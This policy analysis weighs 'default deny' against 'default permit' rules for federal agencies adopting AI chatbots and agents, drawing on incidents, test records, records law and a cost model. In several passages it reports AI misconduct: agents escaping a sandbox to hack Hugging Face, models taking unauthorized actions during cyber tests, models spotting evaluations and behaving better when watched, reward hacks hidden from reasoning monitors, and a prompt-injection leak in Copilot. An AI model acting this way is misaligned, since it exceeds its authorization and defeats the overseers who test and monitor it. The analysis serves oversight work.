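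A public website uses default permit, since anyone may read it. Requiring every visitor to apply for access would have kept out the agents, but also the researchers and parents for whom the department publishes the data. In this case, the ordinary defenses behind the pages appear to have been enough.

### The FedRAMP director's response

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman told companies that say they can't fix a known, exploitable flaw on an internet-facing system within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." He said the incident had "unequivocally changed" cybersecurity and that human teams alone could not match the speed of such attacks.

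Under FedRAMP's existing rules, a provider should begin reducing the risk from the most serious flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential harm. These are flaws that attackers can reach over the internet and will probably exploit. Companies on the 20x route must also verify the state of their automated systems at least every three days. FedRAMP states that a provider who follows its rules will meet the timelines in CISA's patching directive. It also states that its rules go further than CISA's by requiring providers to consider whether an attacker could reach a flaw over the internet even if the flawed system is not directly exposed.

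Faster patching would have done little against the July attack, at least in its opening stages, because the models used stolen credentials and flaws that nobody had reported. Patching deadlines help against later attackers, who learn of a flaw after it becomes public and look for companies that have not fixed it. That is still a good reason to have deadlines, but Waterman was citing a different problem.

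Taken literally, Waterman's remark would be a default deny rule for vendors based on how quickly they fix things. But he announced no new enforcement and did not say that any provider would lose its place in the marketplace.

### Slow approval and the defenders

Hugging Face's response to the attack is the best evidence that waiting for tools can hurt defenders. Its security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attack events. The models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, while the attacker, as Hugging Face put it, "was bound by no usage policy". The team switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

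Companies' filters caused that delay, but a federal team could also be held up by its government's approval process. If a benefits office found an intruder on a Saturday and filters kept its approved chatbot from reading the logs, the office could not authorize a substitute by Sunday. An agency under default deny therefore has to approve its emergency tools, including at least one that will handle attack data, before it needs them.

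Defenders also want models that find flaws. Microsoft had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, and in April 2026 alone the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. A manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. Agencies that run SharePoint benefit when Microsoft fixes those bugs, even if, unlike CISA, they don't have Mythos themselves. Because the model found bugs faster than engineers could fix them, giving more agencies access to it would help only where someone has time to act on the results.

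Attackers do not wait for government approval to use AI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director who sits on OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack "an inflection point" in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). He asked how defenders could catch up by using AI to find flaws, patch them and respond to break-ins.

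Most of the other experts in the article gave reasons not to rush approval. They doubted that AI agents had made existing security practices obsolete, because the attack relied on familiar steps such as stealing credentials and moving between connected systems. An agent takes those steps faster and doesn't tire or lose interest. If the experts are right, agencies can gain much of the available protection from patching, separating their networks and guarding credentials, none of which requires a frontier model.

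Slow approval matters most for the agencies least able to do these things. Michael Leland of the browser company Island told Nextgov/FCW that some civilian agencies lack the infrastructure and talent because they have never needed them. A model that reads logs and suggests repairs might help such an agency more than it would help the Pentagon. But an agency with few security staff would also have trouble supervising an agent with access to its network. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks a federal version of the Hugging Face incident could begin with authorized testing, when an AI tool probing an agency's defenses enters a system it was not meant to access.

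Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, argues for separate controls that make it technically impossible for an agent to reach certain systems, because an agent can bypass instructions to stay out. An agency could then approve a defensive tool quickly and still apply default deny to its actions. Xage sells security products, as do most of the companies whose staff spoke to Nextgov/FCW. An executive at one of these companies put the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10". That number is a guess, but the reasons behind it are sound, including aging networks and contractors who work on both federal and commercial systems.

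### What the incident record leaves out

Most leaks through unsanctioned use go unreported. The CISA upload became public because it took place under a recorded exception, set off warnings, and led four officials to speak to a reporter. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's medical file into a personal chatbot account at home, no warning goes off, and the agency may never learn of it. An agency that monitors its staff closely may therefore record more leaks than one that doesn't, even if fewer occur. The surveys of public employees suggest that many use unapproved tools, but they don't show how often sensitive data goes into them.

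The record also leaves out the leaks that bans prevented. Several agencies blocked public chatbots in 2023, and some of their staff would otherwise have entered something they shouldn't have. No agency can count those leaks, or the fraud and errors that a blocked tool would have caught. Counting the leaks would strengthen the case for default deny, while counting the fraud and errors would strengthen the case for default permit, and there is no good way to tell which omission is larger.

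Outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them about incidents inside the companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been misusing the package system since May. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its authorized boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Cable and colleagues found their cases in public web archives, which required no company's cooperation but contained only the traffic they happened to capture.

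The known cases are too few to estimate how often each default fails, but they show how the failures happen. The most promising remedy in the table is usually a limit on data, access or actions, which either default could include.

| Incident | Default in force | What went wrong | Would the other default have prevented it? | What might have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA upload to ChatGPT, 2025 | Default deny, with an exception | An official entered sensitive documents under the exception | No. Default permit would have opened the tool to more people | Software that blocks marked files, or an approved tool cleared for them |
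| Theft of State Department email, 2023 | Default deny for cloud services | Hackers used tokens signed with a Microsoft key | No. Agencies would probably have used the same service | Better protection of keys, and reviewers who checked it |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Default deny, in agencies that had approved Copilot | A hostile email could make the assistant leak private data | No. Staff could have connected the same assistant | Limits on what the assistant reads and where its answers can send data |
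| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Default deny inside OpenAI's sandbox; no agency rule applied | Models escaped through a flaw in a permitted service | No. An open connection would have made escape easier | Independent controls, and action on the warning signs in May |
| Agents probing government websites, 2026 | Default permit for visitors | Agents used public sites in unintended ways, and hacking attempts failed | Yes, but the public would have lost access too | Ordinary website security, which appears to have held |

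## What each default lets overseers see of model behavior

The people who oversee the government's use of AI, including the officials who sign authorizations to operate (ATOs), inspectors general, GAO and committees of Congress, can't watch every answer a chatbot gives. They learn of misbehavior, such as inventing the contents of a file or taking a step nobody asked for, from tests run before staff use the model, logs of what it did, or reports from users.

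### Tests before use

Default deny gives testers time to examine a model before staff use it, because staff have to wait for the agency's approval. Under default permit, staff can start using a model the day it comes out, while testers are still evaluating it. But federal approval processes rarely include tests of a model's behavior. FedRAMP's assessors examine the security around the model, CAISI doesn't have to send its results to authorizing officials, and an agency can satisfy M-26-04 with the vendor's own documents. Agencies must test AI before deployment only for high-impact uses.

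Tests also miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 summaries of claimants' files. If the benefits office tries it on 200 old claims, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. The office would need to test about 3,000 claims for a 95 percent chance.

A larger test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misbehavior on these tests fell unexpectedly to 0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at spotting tests and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with spotting tests, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. An agency that had relied on the first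 figure would have had a misleading number in its approval file, and could not have corrected it without access to the inside of the model.

Reading a model's answers doesn't always reveal the problem either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers found these cases by translating the model's internal activity into text.

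Testing still turns up serious problems. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside firm's test environment wrongly gave them internet access. Days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. The models ran without their cyber safeguards in all these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a caseworker's chatbot would do the same. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness would matter to an office that plans to tell an agent to clear a backlog of claims.

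The government may have to keep some of its tests private. *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, reports that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work score as safer on benchmarks. An agency that publishes its full test set could therefore make later models look better than they are. If it withholds the test set, though, outsiders can't check it.

### Logs during use

A log can record who used a chatbot, what they typed, what it answered and, for an agent, which files it opened and what it changed. Under default deny, an authorizing official can withhold approval until the vendor supplies all of this. FedRAMP already requires logging, but mainly so that investigators can reconstruct a break-in. A security log might record that a caseworker uploaded a file at 9:14 but not that the chatbot's summary left out the claimant's disability payments.

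Under a default permit rule like Interior's, staff can use personal accounts, in which case the employee and the AI company hold the conversation history. The department's network might record that a laptop connected to the website. If the employee uses a phone at home, the department has no record.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and GAO found that agencies don't reliably read even the security reports that cloud companies send them. An agency can get more out of a log by turning it into a test. *AI safety at the frontier* also reports that replaying real conversations measures misbehavior more accurately. The benefits office could save a month of caseworkers' prompts and run them through the new model before switching. This would help with both weaknesses of testing, since there would be thousands of prompts and they would look like ordinary work.

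A complete log of those prompts would also contain claimants' medical and income records, which the office would have to protect as carefully as the originals. That is a fair reason to delete the logs after a set period, but not a reason to keep no logs at all.

### Reports from users

M-26-04 requires vendors to give users a way to report answers that violate its two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A caseworker could report a false summary, but neither principle clearly covers an agent that changes an address without permission. The vendor supplies the reporting channel, so an agency that wants copies of the reports should ask for them in the contract.

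For high-impact uses, OMB also requires agencies to collect feedback from users and the public where appropriate. Claimants may be the best source because someone who loses benefits over a wrong summary has a strong reason to complain.

Caseworkers will miss most mistakes. If the office produces 100,000 summaries a year and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, there are 100 mistakes to find. If caseworkers check a tenth of the summaries against the file and report a fifth of the mistakes they see, the vendor gets two reports. The checking and reporting rates are invented, but staff would have to be much more diligent for the vendor to hear about most of the mistakes.

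The reports that do arrive will also be unrepresentative. Users notice when a model refuses a request, which is how Anthropic learned of the CDC's trouble with Claude, but they won't notice that a fluent summary left something out unless they open the original file. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people complain about access controls mainly when they are wrongly refused, so vendors will hear a lot about chatbots that refuse too much.

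The default rule affects who is willing to report a model's mistakes. Under default deny, an employee who used a banned chatbot would have to admit to breaking the rule to report an error it made. Under default permit, the employee can report the error without that admission. But M-26-04 covers models that agencies buy, so an employee using a personal account can report only through whatever feedback button the company offers consumers.

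### What each default promises

The best oversight argument for default deny is that it gives the government leverage. A vendor that wants a contract will hand over test results, agree to keep logs and promise notice of new versions. Once thousands of staff depend on the product, the vendor has less reason to do so. FedRAMP had this problem with Microsoft's GCC High. Default deny also leaves fewer products to watch, so an inspector general with a small team can study each one more closely.

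Approving a chatbot does not by itself show an agency how the chatbot behaves. The Department of Veterans Affairs supplied its clinical staff's chatbots itself, so it had leverage and few products to monitor. But it had not labeled them high-impact, so nothing required it to review what they wrote, and its inspector general found that it had a limited ability to monitor errors. Staff may reasonably assume that an approved chatbot's behavior has been examined even when it has not.

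A good argument for default permit is that wide use exposes failures that tests miss. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 summaries would probably not appear in a test on 200 claims, but it would happen about 100 times in a year of 100,000 summaries. Staff will also use the model in ways that no tester thought of. Companies learn from use in this way. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page listed a report on unintended actions the company had seen in evaluations and in its own internal use of Claude.

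Supporters of more open rules argue that approved accounts give the agency records, while a ban pushes staff onto personal accounts that don't. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency made roughly this argument when it recommended opening access to public chatbots.

Both arguments depend on who keeps the logs. Anthropic learns from its own staff's use because it can see what the model did. When an Interior employee's personal chatbot invents a regulation, the department usually can't see it, and neither can the next employee to ask the same question. Without logs, overseers learn little more about model behavior from wide use than from an approval gate that never inspects it. The argument about accounts supports supplying approved ones, which an agency can do just as easily under default deny. GSA's shared platform, USAi, already gives agencies dashboards of staff use, though usage counts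 don't show how often the models make mistakes.

### Which records agencies have to keep

Agencies' annual inventories are the most visible record of government AI, and they list uses, not failures. Default deny makes them somewhat more complete because each approval creates documentation that compilers can use. Staff who open a public chatbot in a browser leave nothing similar. Even so, auditors have found the inventories incomplete, and the Agriculture Department's case showed that a tool can run for a long time with no approval to trace.

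Federal records law extends further, to individual prompts and answers. In August 2026 William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance covers only records law, not policy on AI governance, privacy or security.

Using a chatbot does not by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives. Each agency decides for itself whether the material is a record based on what happens to it afterward, such as whether staff relied on it for a decision, passed it to colleagues or saved it in an agency system.

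| Material | Probably a federal record | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff saved them in an agency system and circulated them or used them for official purposes | Staff kept them only for their own convenience |
| Answers | Staff saved them in an agency system and used them for official business | Nobody acted on them |
| Logs of use ("audit trails") | The agency captured them for official business, such as an investigation | They merely exist inside the AI system |
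| Meeting summaries | Staff circulated them, or they serve as the official record | A user made them as a personal reminder |
| Software | The agency wrote it, paid a contractor to write it, or significantly modified a commercial product | A commercial product, such as Gemini or ChatGPT, that the agency has not significantly modified |

The National Archives gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot preliminary questions for a white paper, changes topic and never uses the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, even though she had switched on the feature that saves her history. In another example, a security office suspects an employee of misusing the agency's AI platform and saves a log of that person's activity for its investigation, and the log becomes a record.

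These rules are awkward for overseers of model behavior. If a caseworker spots a mistake in a chatbot's summary and throws the summary away, the agency probably doesn't have to keep it, because nobody acted on it. If the caseworker believes the summary and denies the claim, the agency probably does have to keep it. Requiring agencies to keep only the mistakes that staff relied on is right for a claimant who appeals, but an evaluator who wanted to know how often the chatbot is wrong would also need the mistakes that staff caught.

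Retention periods make this worse. An agency may destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial purposes, once it has no more use for the record. It may destroy an "intermediary" record once staff have created the later record that draws on it. A chatbot's first draft of a letter could count as intermediary, and if the agency destroyed it, nobody could compare it with the supervisor's corrected version.

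Under National Archives guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic passively stores. The chat history in an employee's personal account is therefore usually outside the agency's records unless the employee adds part of it. Together, Interior's rule and the records guidance allow employees to do a great deal of government work with AI without leaving anything for an overseer to examine.

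An agency can still keep more. Under the guidance, an agency that decides it needs prompts for legal or business reasons should treat them as records. The National Archives mentions that an agency might require staff who handle public information requests to save the prompts they used to search for documents, since it may later have to explain the search in court. The benefits office could do the same for every prompt involving a claimant's file. Records of testing and evaluation have their own retention schedules, so an agency that tests its chatbot has to keep the results for a set time.

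### Estimating use from published documents

Outsiders who doubt the inventories can examine what agencies publish. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study presented at a workshop in July, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran government documents through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram splits each document into sections, classifies each one and returns the share it judges AI-generated.

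The sample contained 3,068 documents from ten sources, four American and six Chinese. It included up to 100 documents per source from each of 2021 (before ChatGPT existed), 2024, 2025 and 2026 (through April 25). In 2021 the average share of AI text was between 0 and 1 percent for every source. By 2026 the pooled average was 5 percent for the American sources (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 11 percent) and 7 percent for the Chinese ones (2 to 12 percent).

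| Source | Documents, 2026 | Average share flagged as AI text | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 100 | 14% | 9 to 21% |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7 to 19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2 to 21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4 to 17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0 to 20% |
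| *Federal Register* documents mentioning AI | 86 | 1% | 0 to 3% |

Only the first four sources have a statistically significant signal. The three remaining Chinese sources, all from the central government's policy website, averaged 1 percent or less. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no signal from the White House science office, but they had only five of its releases from 2026.

The 2021 figures are the best check on false alarms because almost nobody in government was writing with a chatbot then. Nearly everything the detector flagged from that year was a mistake, and it flagged almost nothing. Atkinson and O'Bryan have no matching figure for AI text the detector missed. Paraphrasing and deliberate evasion can defeat such programs, so the 2026 numbers could be too low. They could also be too high if officials have begun to write more like the chatbots they read, which a 2021 baseline can't rule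 out. Pangram, which helped fund the study, performed best among commercial detectors in independent tests, but there is little independent evidence on how well it handles Chinese.

Atkinson and O'Bryan also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, inspect a random sample of 200 documents to check whether they had been collected properly. The first pass found seven pages with no real content, so they searched the whole collection and repaired 28 documents. After the repairs, 198 of the 200 had real content, 139 were clean, 60 had minor stray text and one had a lot. The model also flagged 19 dates as suspicious, most of them wrongly. This check assessed the collection and did not test the detector.

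The American result rests mostly on *Military Review*, whose essays are largely by serving officers and defense researchers, so it is weak evidence about how agencies make decisions. The method also measures AI use rather than misbehavior, since a document written entirely by AI may be accurate. It can't be applied to a benefits office's letters, because the office doesn't publish them.

The detector is useful mainly because it works the same way under either default and needs no cooperation from the agency. The surveys of unsanctioned use couldn't compare staff under a ban with similar staff who had permission. Someone could now run the detector on a few years of Interior's public documents and look for a jump after February 2026, when the department opened access to public chatbots, then do the same for an agency that kept its block. A steady rise at both would suggest that the ban had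 made little difference. The detector can't yet reliably tell which model wrote a passage, so it would not separate use of approved tools from use of unapproved ones.

### How far to trust the monitors

An agency that keeps good logs still has to decide how much to trust them. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and reading it has been one of the most useful ways to catch a model taking a shortcut. Google has published a clear example of how this method can fail.

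In training, a model earns a score for completing tasks, and it may find a shortcut that earns the score without doing the work. Developers call this reward hacking. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

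- Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google presents this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This was one small run, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full-scale model. But an agency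 buying a model usually can't tell whether its developer has made the same mistake.

Models' written reasoning may become less informative even when developers are careful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that reached agencies in July. An agency that upgraded from Sol to Astra would get a more capable model, but its logs would be less useful.

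Anthropic's approach is to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that trains one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of the activity. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Agencies should take this admission at face value, because Anthropic has more reason than any other company to promote the monitors.

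A civilian agency could rarely run such a monitor itself. The monitor needs the model's weights, which M-26-04 advises agencies not to demand, so an agency using a closed model depends on the vendor. An agency running an open-weight model on its own servers could use the trained versions of their tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for popular open models, but it would need staff who know how to use them.

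Logs of actions are more reliable than the model's own account, because the agency's own systems can record them. If a chatbot tells a caseworker that it compared the bank statements with the application, the file server's log shows whether it opened the bank statements. Overseers can't learn from such logs why the model skipped a file or whether it misread one it opened, but they could catch an agent that changed an address it had no reason to touch.

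The weakness of monitoring matters more under default permit, which depends on catching problems after staff start using a model. Default deny depends more on tests, and a model that recognizes a test can pass when it shouldn't. Under either rule, an agency would be unwise to let an AI agent take serious actions with monitoring as the only safeguard.

### Many agencies on one model

Default deny keeps the number of products small, which makes them easier to watch, but many agencies may then depend on the same model. Few AI products have full FedRAMP 20x certification so far, and GSA's discount gives agencies a reason to choose OpenAI's models.

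Suppose that each model has a 5 percent chance per year of developing a serious hidden flaw, and that 20 agencies each rely on one model. If they all use the same model, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are affected. If they are divided evenly among five models that fail independently, the chance that at least one group of four is affected rises to about 23 percent, but the chance that all 20 are affected falls to about one in three million. The expected number of affected agencies is one per year in both cases. Using several models therefore replaces a small chance of a government-wide failure with a larger chance of a limited one. For a benefits system, that is usually better, since unaffected agencies can lend staff and their results provide a baseline for comparison.

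Models from different vendors don't fail independently, because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods, and every frontier model sometimes follows planted instructions. Five vendors therefore give less protection than they would if their models failed independently, but they still protect against problems specific to one company, such as a bad update or a stolen signing key.

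When every agency uses the same model, overseers benefit because a flaw found at one agency is relevant to all of them. But an inspector general can't look up which other agencies depend on a product, so warning them falls mostly to the vendor, which has a commercial reason to downplay the problem.

An agency can also find errors cheaply by using two models. The benefits office could run 100 claims a month through a second approved model and have a person read the files where the two summaries disagree. This check would miss mistakes that both models make, but it doesn't rely on either model's reasoning or on a caseworker suspecting a mistake.

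Under default permit, staff can choose any chatbot but may still mostly choose the same popular one, and if they use personal accounts, the agency won't know which. The agency then depends on one model without anyone noticing until the company changes the model or the service goes down.

Dependence also weakens the main safeguard of default permit, the power to remove a tool. The February order against Anthropic took effect quickly partly because agencies had other models on USAi. FedRAMP found it much harder to refuse GCC High, which agencies already relied on. If an agency's caseworkers used a single model for every file and that model proved flawed, the agency would have to keep using it or stop work. The longer the agency had relied on the model, the fewer of its staff would remember how to process a claim without it.

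## Comparing the costs, and rules that combine the two defaults

Officials have the most freedom to choose a default before their agency depends on a tool, but that is also when they know the least about it. A simple model of the tradeoff considers one proposed use of one tool, such as summarizing claimants' files with a new chatbot, and compares letting staff start now with making them wait for a review.

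- q is the share of such uses that would do serious harm.
- d is the share of those harmful uses that a review catches and stops.
- L is the loss from one harmful use, in dollars.
- M is the extra monitoring that default permit needs.
- B is the monthly benefit of a sound use.
- R is the length of the review in months.
- K is the cost of the review.
- W is the harm from unsanctioned use while staff wait.

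Under default permit, the expected cost is q·L + M. Under default deny, the review stops some of the harm, which leaves q·(1 − d)·L. But the agency also loses (1 − q)·B·R in delayed benefits, pays K and suffers W. Subtracting one total from the other shows that default deny costs less when

q·d·L + M > (1 − q)·B·R + K + W

The left side is what default deny saves and the right side is what it costs. Both amounts are averages over many uses, so a 2 percent chance of losing $5 million counts as $100,000.

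### Worked figures

All the figures in this table are invented. In each row q is 2 percent, d is 50 percent, B is $20,000, and M and W are zero.

| Case | L | R | K | Deny saves | Deny costs | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 million | 6 months | $50,000 | $50,000 | $167,600 | Permit |
| Larger loss | $50 million | 6 months | $50,000 | $500,000 | $167,600 | Deny |
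| Faster, shared review | $5 million | 2 months | $5,000 | $50,000 | $44,200 | Deny |

In the starting case, default deny would not save money even if the review were instant, because the review costs as much as it saves. With everything else unchanged, L would have to exceed about $16.8 million for default deny to cost less than default permit. Agencies can also make default deny the less expensive rule by making reviews cheaper, which is the idea behind FedRAMP's shared assessments. If K falls to $5,000, default deny costs less for reviews of up to about 2.3 months.

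The third result is fragile. If the review caught 40 percent of harmful uses instead of 50, it would save $40,000, and default permit would again be cheaper. Default permit would also be cheaper if unsanctioned use during the two months did more than $5,800 of harm. The calculation also leaves out wrongful refusals. If reviewers refused 5 percent of sound uses, and each refusal cost the office another 24 months of benefits, the cost of default deny would rise by $23,520, making it the more expensive rule.

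The value of d depends on what the reviewers examine. FedRAMP's assessors look at security, so they may catch half of the services that would leak data but almost none of the models that would misread a bank statement. If d is 10 percent and the review still takes six months and costs $50,000, L has to exceed about $84 million for the review to be worthwhile. An agency that wants default deny to protect claimants from bad summaries has to test the summaries a model produces as part of its review.

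Too few incidents are known to estimate q or L for a new model, but a state program gives some sense of scale for L. In 2013 Michigan deployed a model to find fraudulent unemployment claims, and it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000 (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). If each false accusation did $2,500 of harm, which is an invented and probably low figure, the total would be $50 million. The loss came from repeating a modest error thousands of times, which an agent could also do.

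W is hard to estimate because default deny doesn't stop everyone. Gallup points out that generative AI is cheap, accessible and simple to use, so public employees can experiment on their own. Staff who use a chatbot without approval get some of its benefits early. They also cause some of the harm the delay was meant to prevent, usually without logs. If half the staff ignore the rule, it therefore prevents less harm and delays fewer benefits than the formula suggests, but the agency still pays for the whole review.

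### How much the tools help

Governments have better evidence on B than on any other term, though most of it is old by the standards of this field. The most widely quoted figure comes from the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), in which 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations had access to the tool from September 30 to December 31, 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

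The time savings are users' own estimates, and nobody timed the work. A survey near the end asked users to choose a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. The researchers used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. About 7,100 people answered. Seventeen percent noticed no clear saving, and 82 percent said they would not want to go back to working without the tool.

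The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK's benefits system, later produced a more careful estimate. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), it surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025 and 2,535 who did not. After adjusting for job, grade and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. That figure still relies on staff's own estimates, and users had volunteered for licenses or been nominated by colleagues, so enthusiasm may explain some of the difference. The trial also excluded the frontline staff who deal with claimants.

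These minutes give a value for B. At an invented cost of $50 an hour and 20 working days a month, 19 minutes a day is worth about $317 a month per person. An office of 63 people would then gain roughly the $20,000 in the worked figures, provided they use the saved time for something useful.

The evidence on that last condition is thin. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive. It added that this was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on the question, so the result does not show that there was no effect. Some staff said they used the time for strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk.

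The department's trial, unlike the larger one, counted time as lost when users threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. The average saving on data analysis then fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer than it would have without the tool. Drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours. The department also watched 11 people work. Copilot users summarized reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for colleagues without it, and did it more accurately. In Excel they were slower and made more mistakes. With so few participants, these sessions can do little more than support the diaries.

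Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) found the same split in a better-designed study at Ireland's central bank, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*. They pre-registered their experiment, meaning they fixed their analysis plan in advance. With AI, staff did a document task 34 percent faster and their answers scored 17 percent higher, but on a data task, quality fell by 12 percent. Programmers seem to gain the most. In *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, Markson (2025) reports that more than 1,000 technical staff in the UK government estimated that coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day.

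Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* reports that the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, warned against assuming that savings per person automatically become savings for the agency. In Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, a senior official who had run AI programs in several departments said "we're lacking good evidence" that Copilot's benefits justify its cost.

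Two trials were much closer to the work of a benefits office. In the first, a randomized trial, caseworkers used a chatbot that helps them navigate the rules of programs such as Medicaid and SNAP (food stamps). It raised their accuracy by 40 percent on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, staff tended to use the chatbot less over time.

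The second trial concerned individual unemployment insurance claims in Colorado, where an examiner often has to ask the worker and the employer follow-up questions about why a job ended. Magesh and colleagues worked with the state's labor department, and their system suggested topics and drafted the questions. They tested it on real past cases by comparing examiners who had the system with examiners who didn't, and a quality assurance team judged the results.

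Examiners rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical files. But examiners with the system did no better and no faster than the control group, although their work may have varied less between examiners. The control group had evidently also improved on the historical files, perhaps because people take more care when researchers are watching. An agency that relied on satisfaction surveys and a before-and-after comparison, as most do, would have credited the AI with the whole improvement and adopted it.

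If B is close to zero for work on claims, waiting loses almost nothing, and default deny and default permit are exactly even in the starting case. If the Los Angeles result holds for questions about rules, delay there loses a real benefit. The evidence of benefit is therefore better for questions about rules, the use that exposes the least data. But there is only one trial of each use, and privacy rules in Colorado limited the researchers to open models that could run inside the state's own system, so a stronger model might have done better.

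### When models improve faster than reviews finish

The UK trials measured tools from late 2024, and the Department for Work and Pensions published its results ten months after its trial ended, by which time models had changed a great deal. METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

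At that rate the time horizon roughly triples during a six-month review. It would have grown more than fourfold in the almost eight months that ChatGPT spent on FedRAMP's priority track. An agency that reviews one version at a time would always approve a version that its vendor had already replaced.

A choice about delay depends on the doubling time, which is a more robust estimate than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

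A model that can finish a day-long programming task may save a caseworker no more time on a two-page letter than its predecessor did, so B doesn't necessarily double every few months too, and default deny doesn't necessarily keep getting more expensive. Better models also raise L, because an office will trust a more capable agent with more steps before a person checks its work. The trend is a strong reason to review quickly but only a weak reason to skip review. If an agency reviews the service once and then tests each new version on a standing set of old claims, R for a new version could fall from months to days.

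### Losses that nobody can reverse

A benefits office can repay a wrongly denied claimant with interest, but it can't retrieve medical records once a stranger has copied them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes how irreversible harm affects decisions under uncertainty, using the example of land development. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but development can't be undone if people come to value the undeveloped land more than expected. Waiting therefore has a value, called quasi-option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

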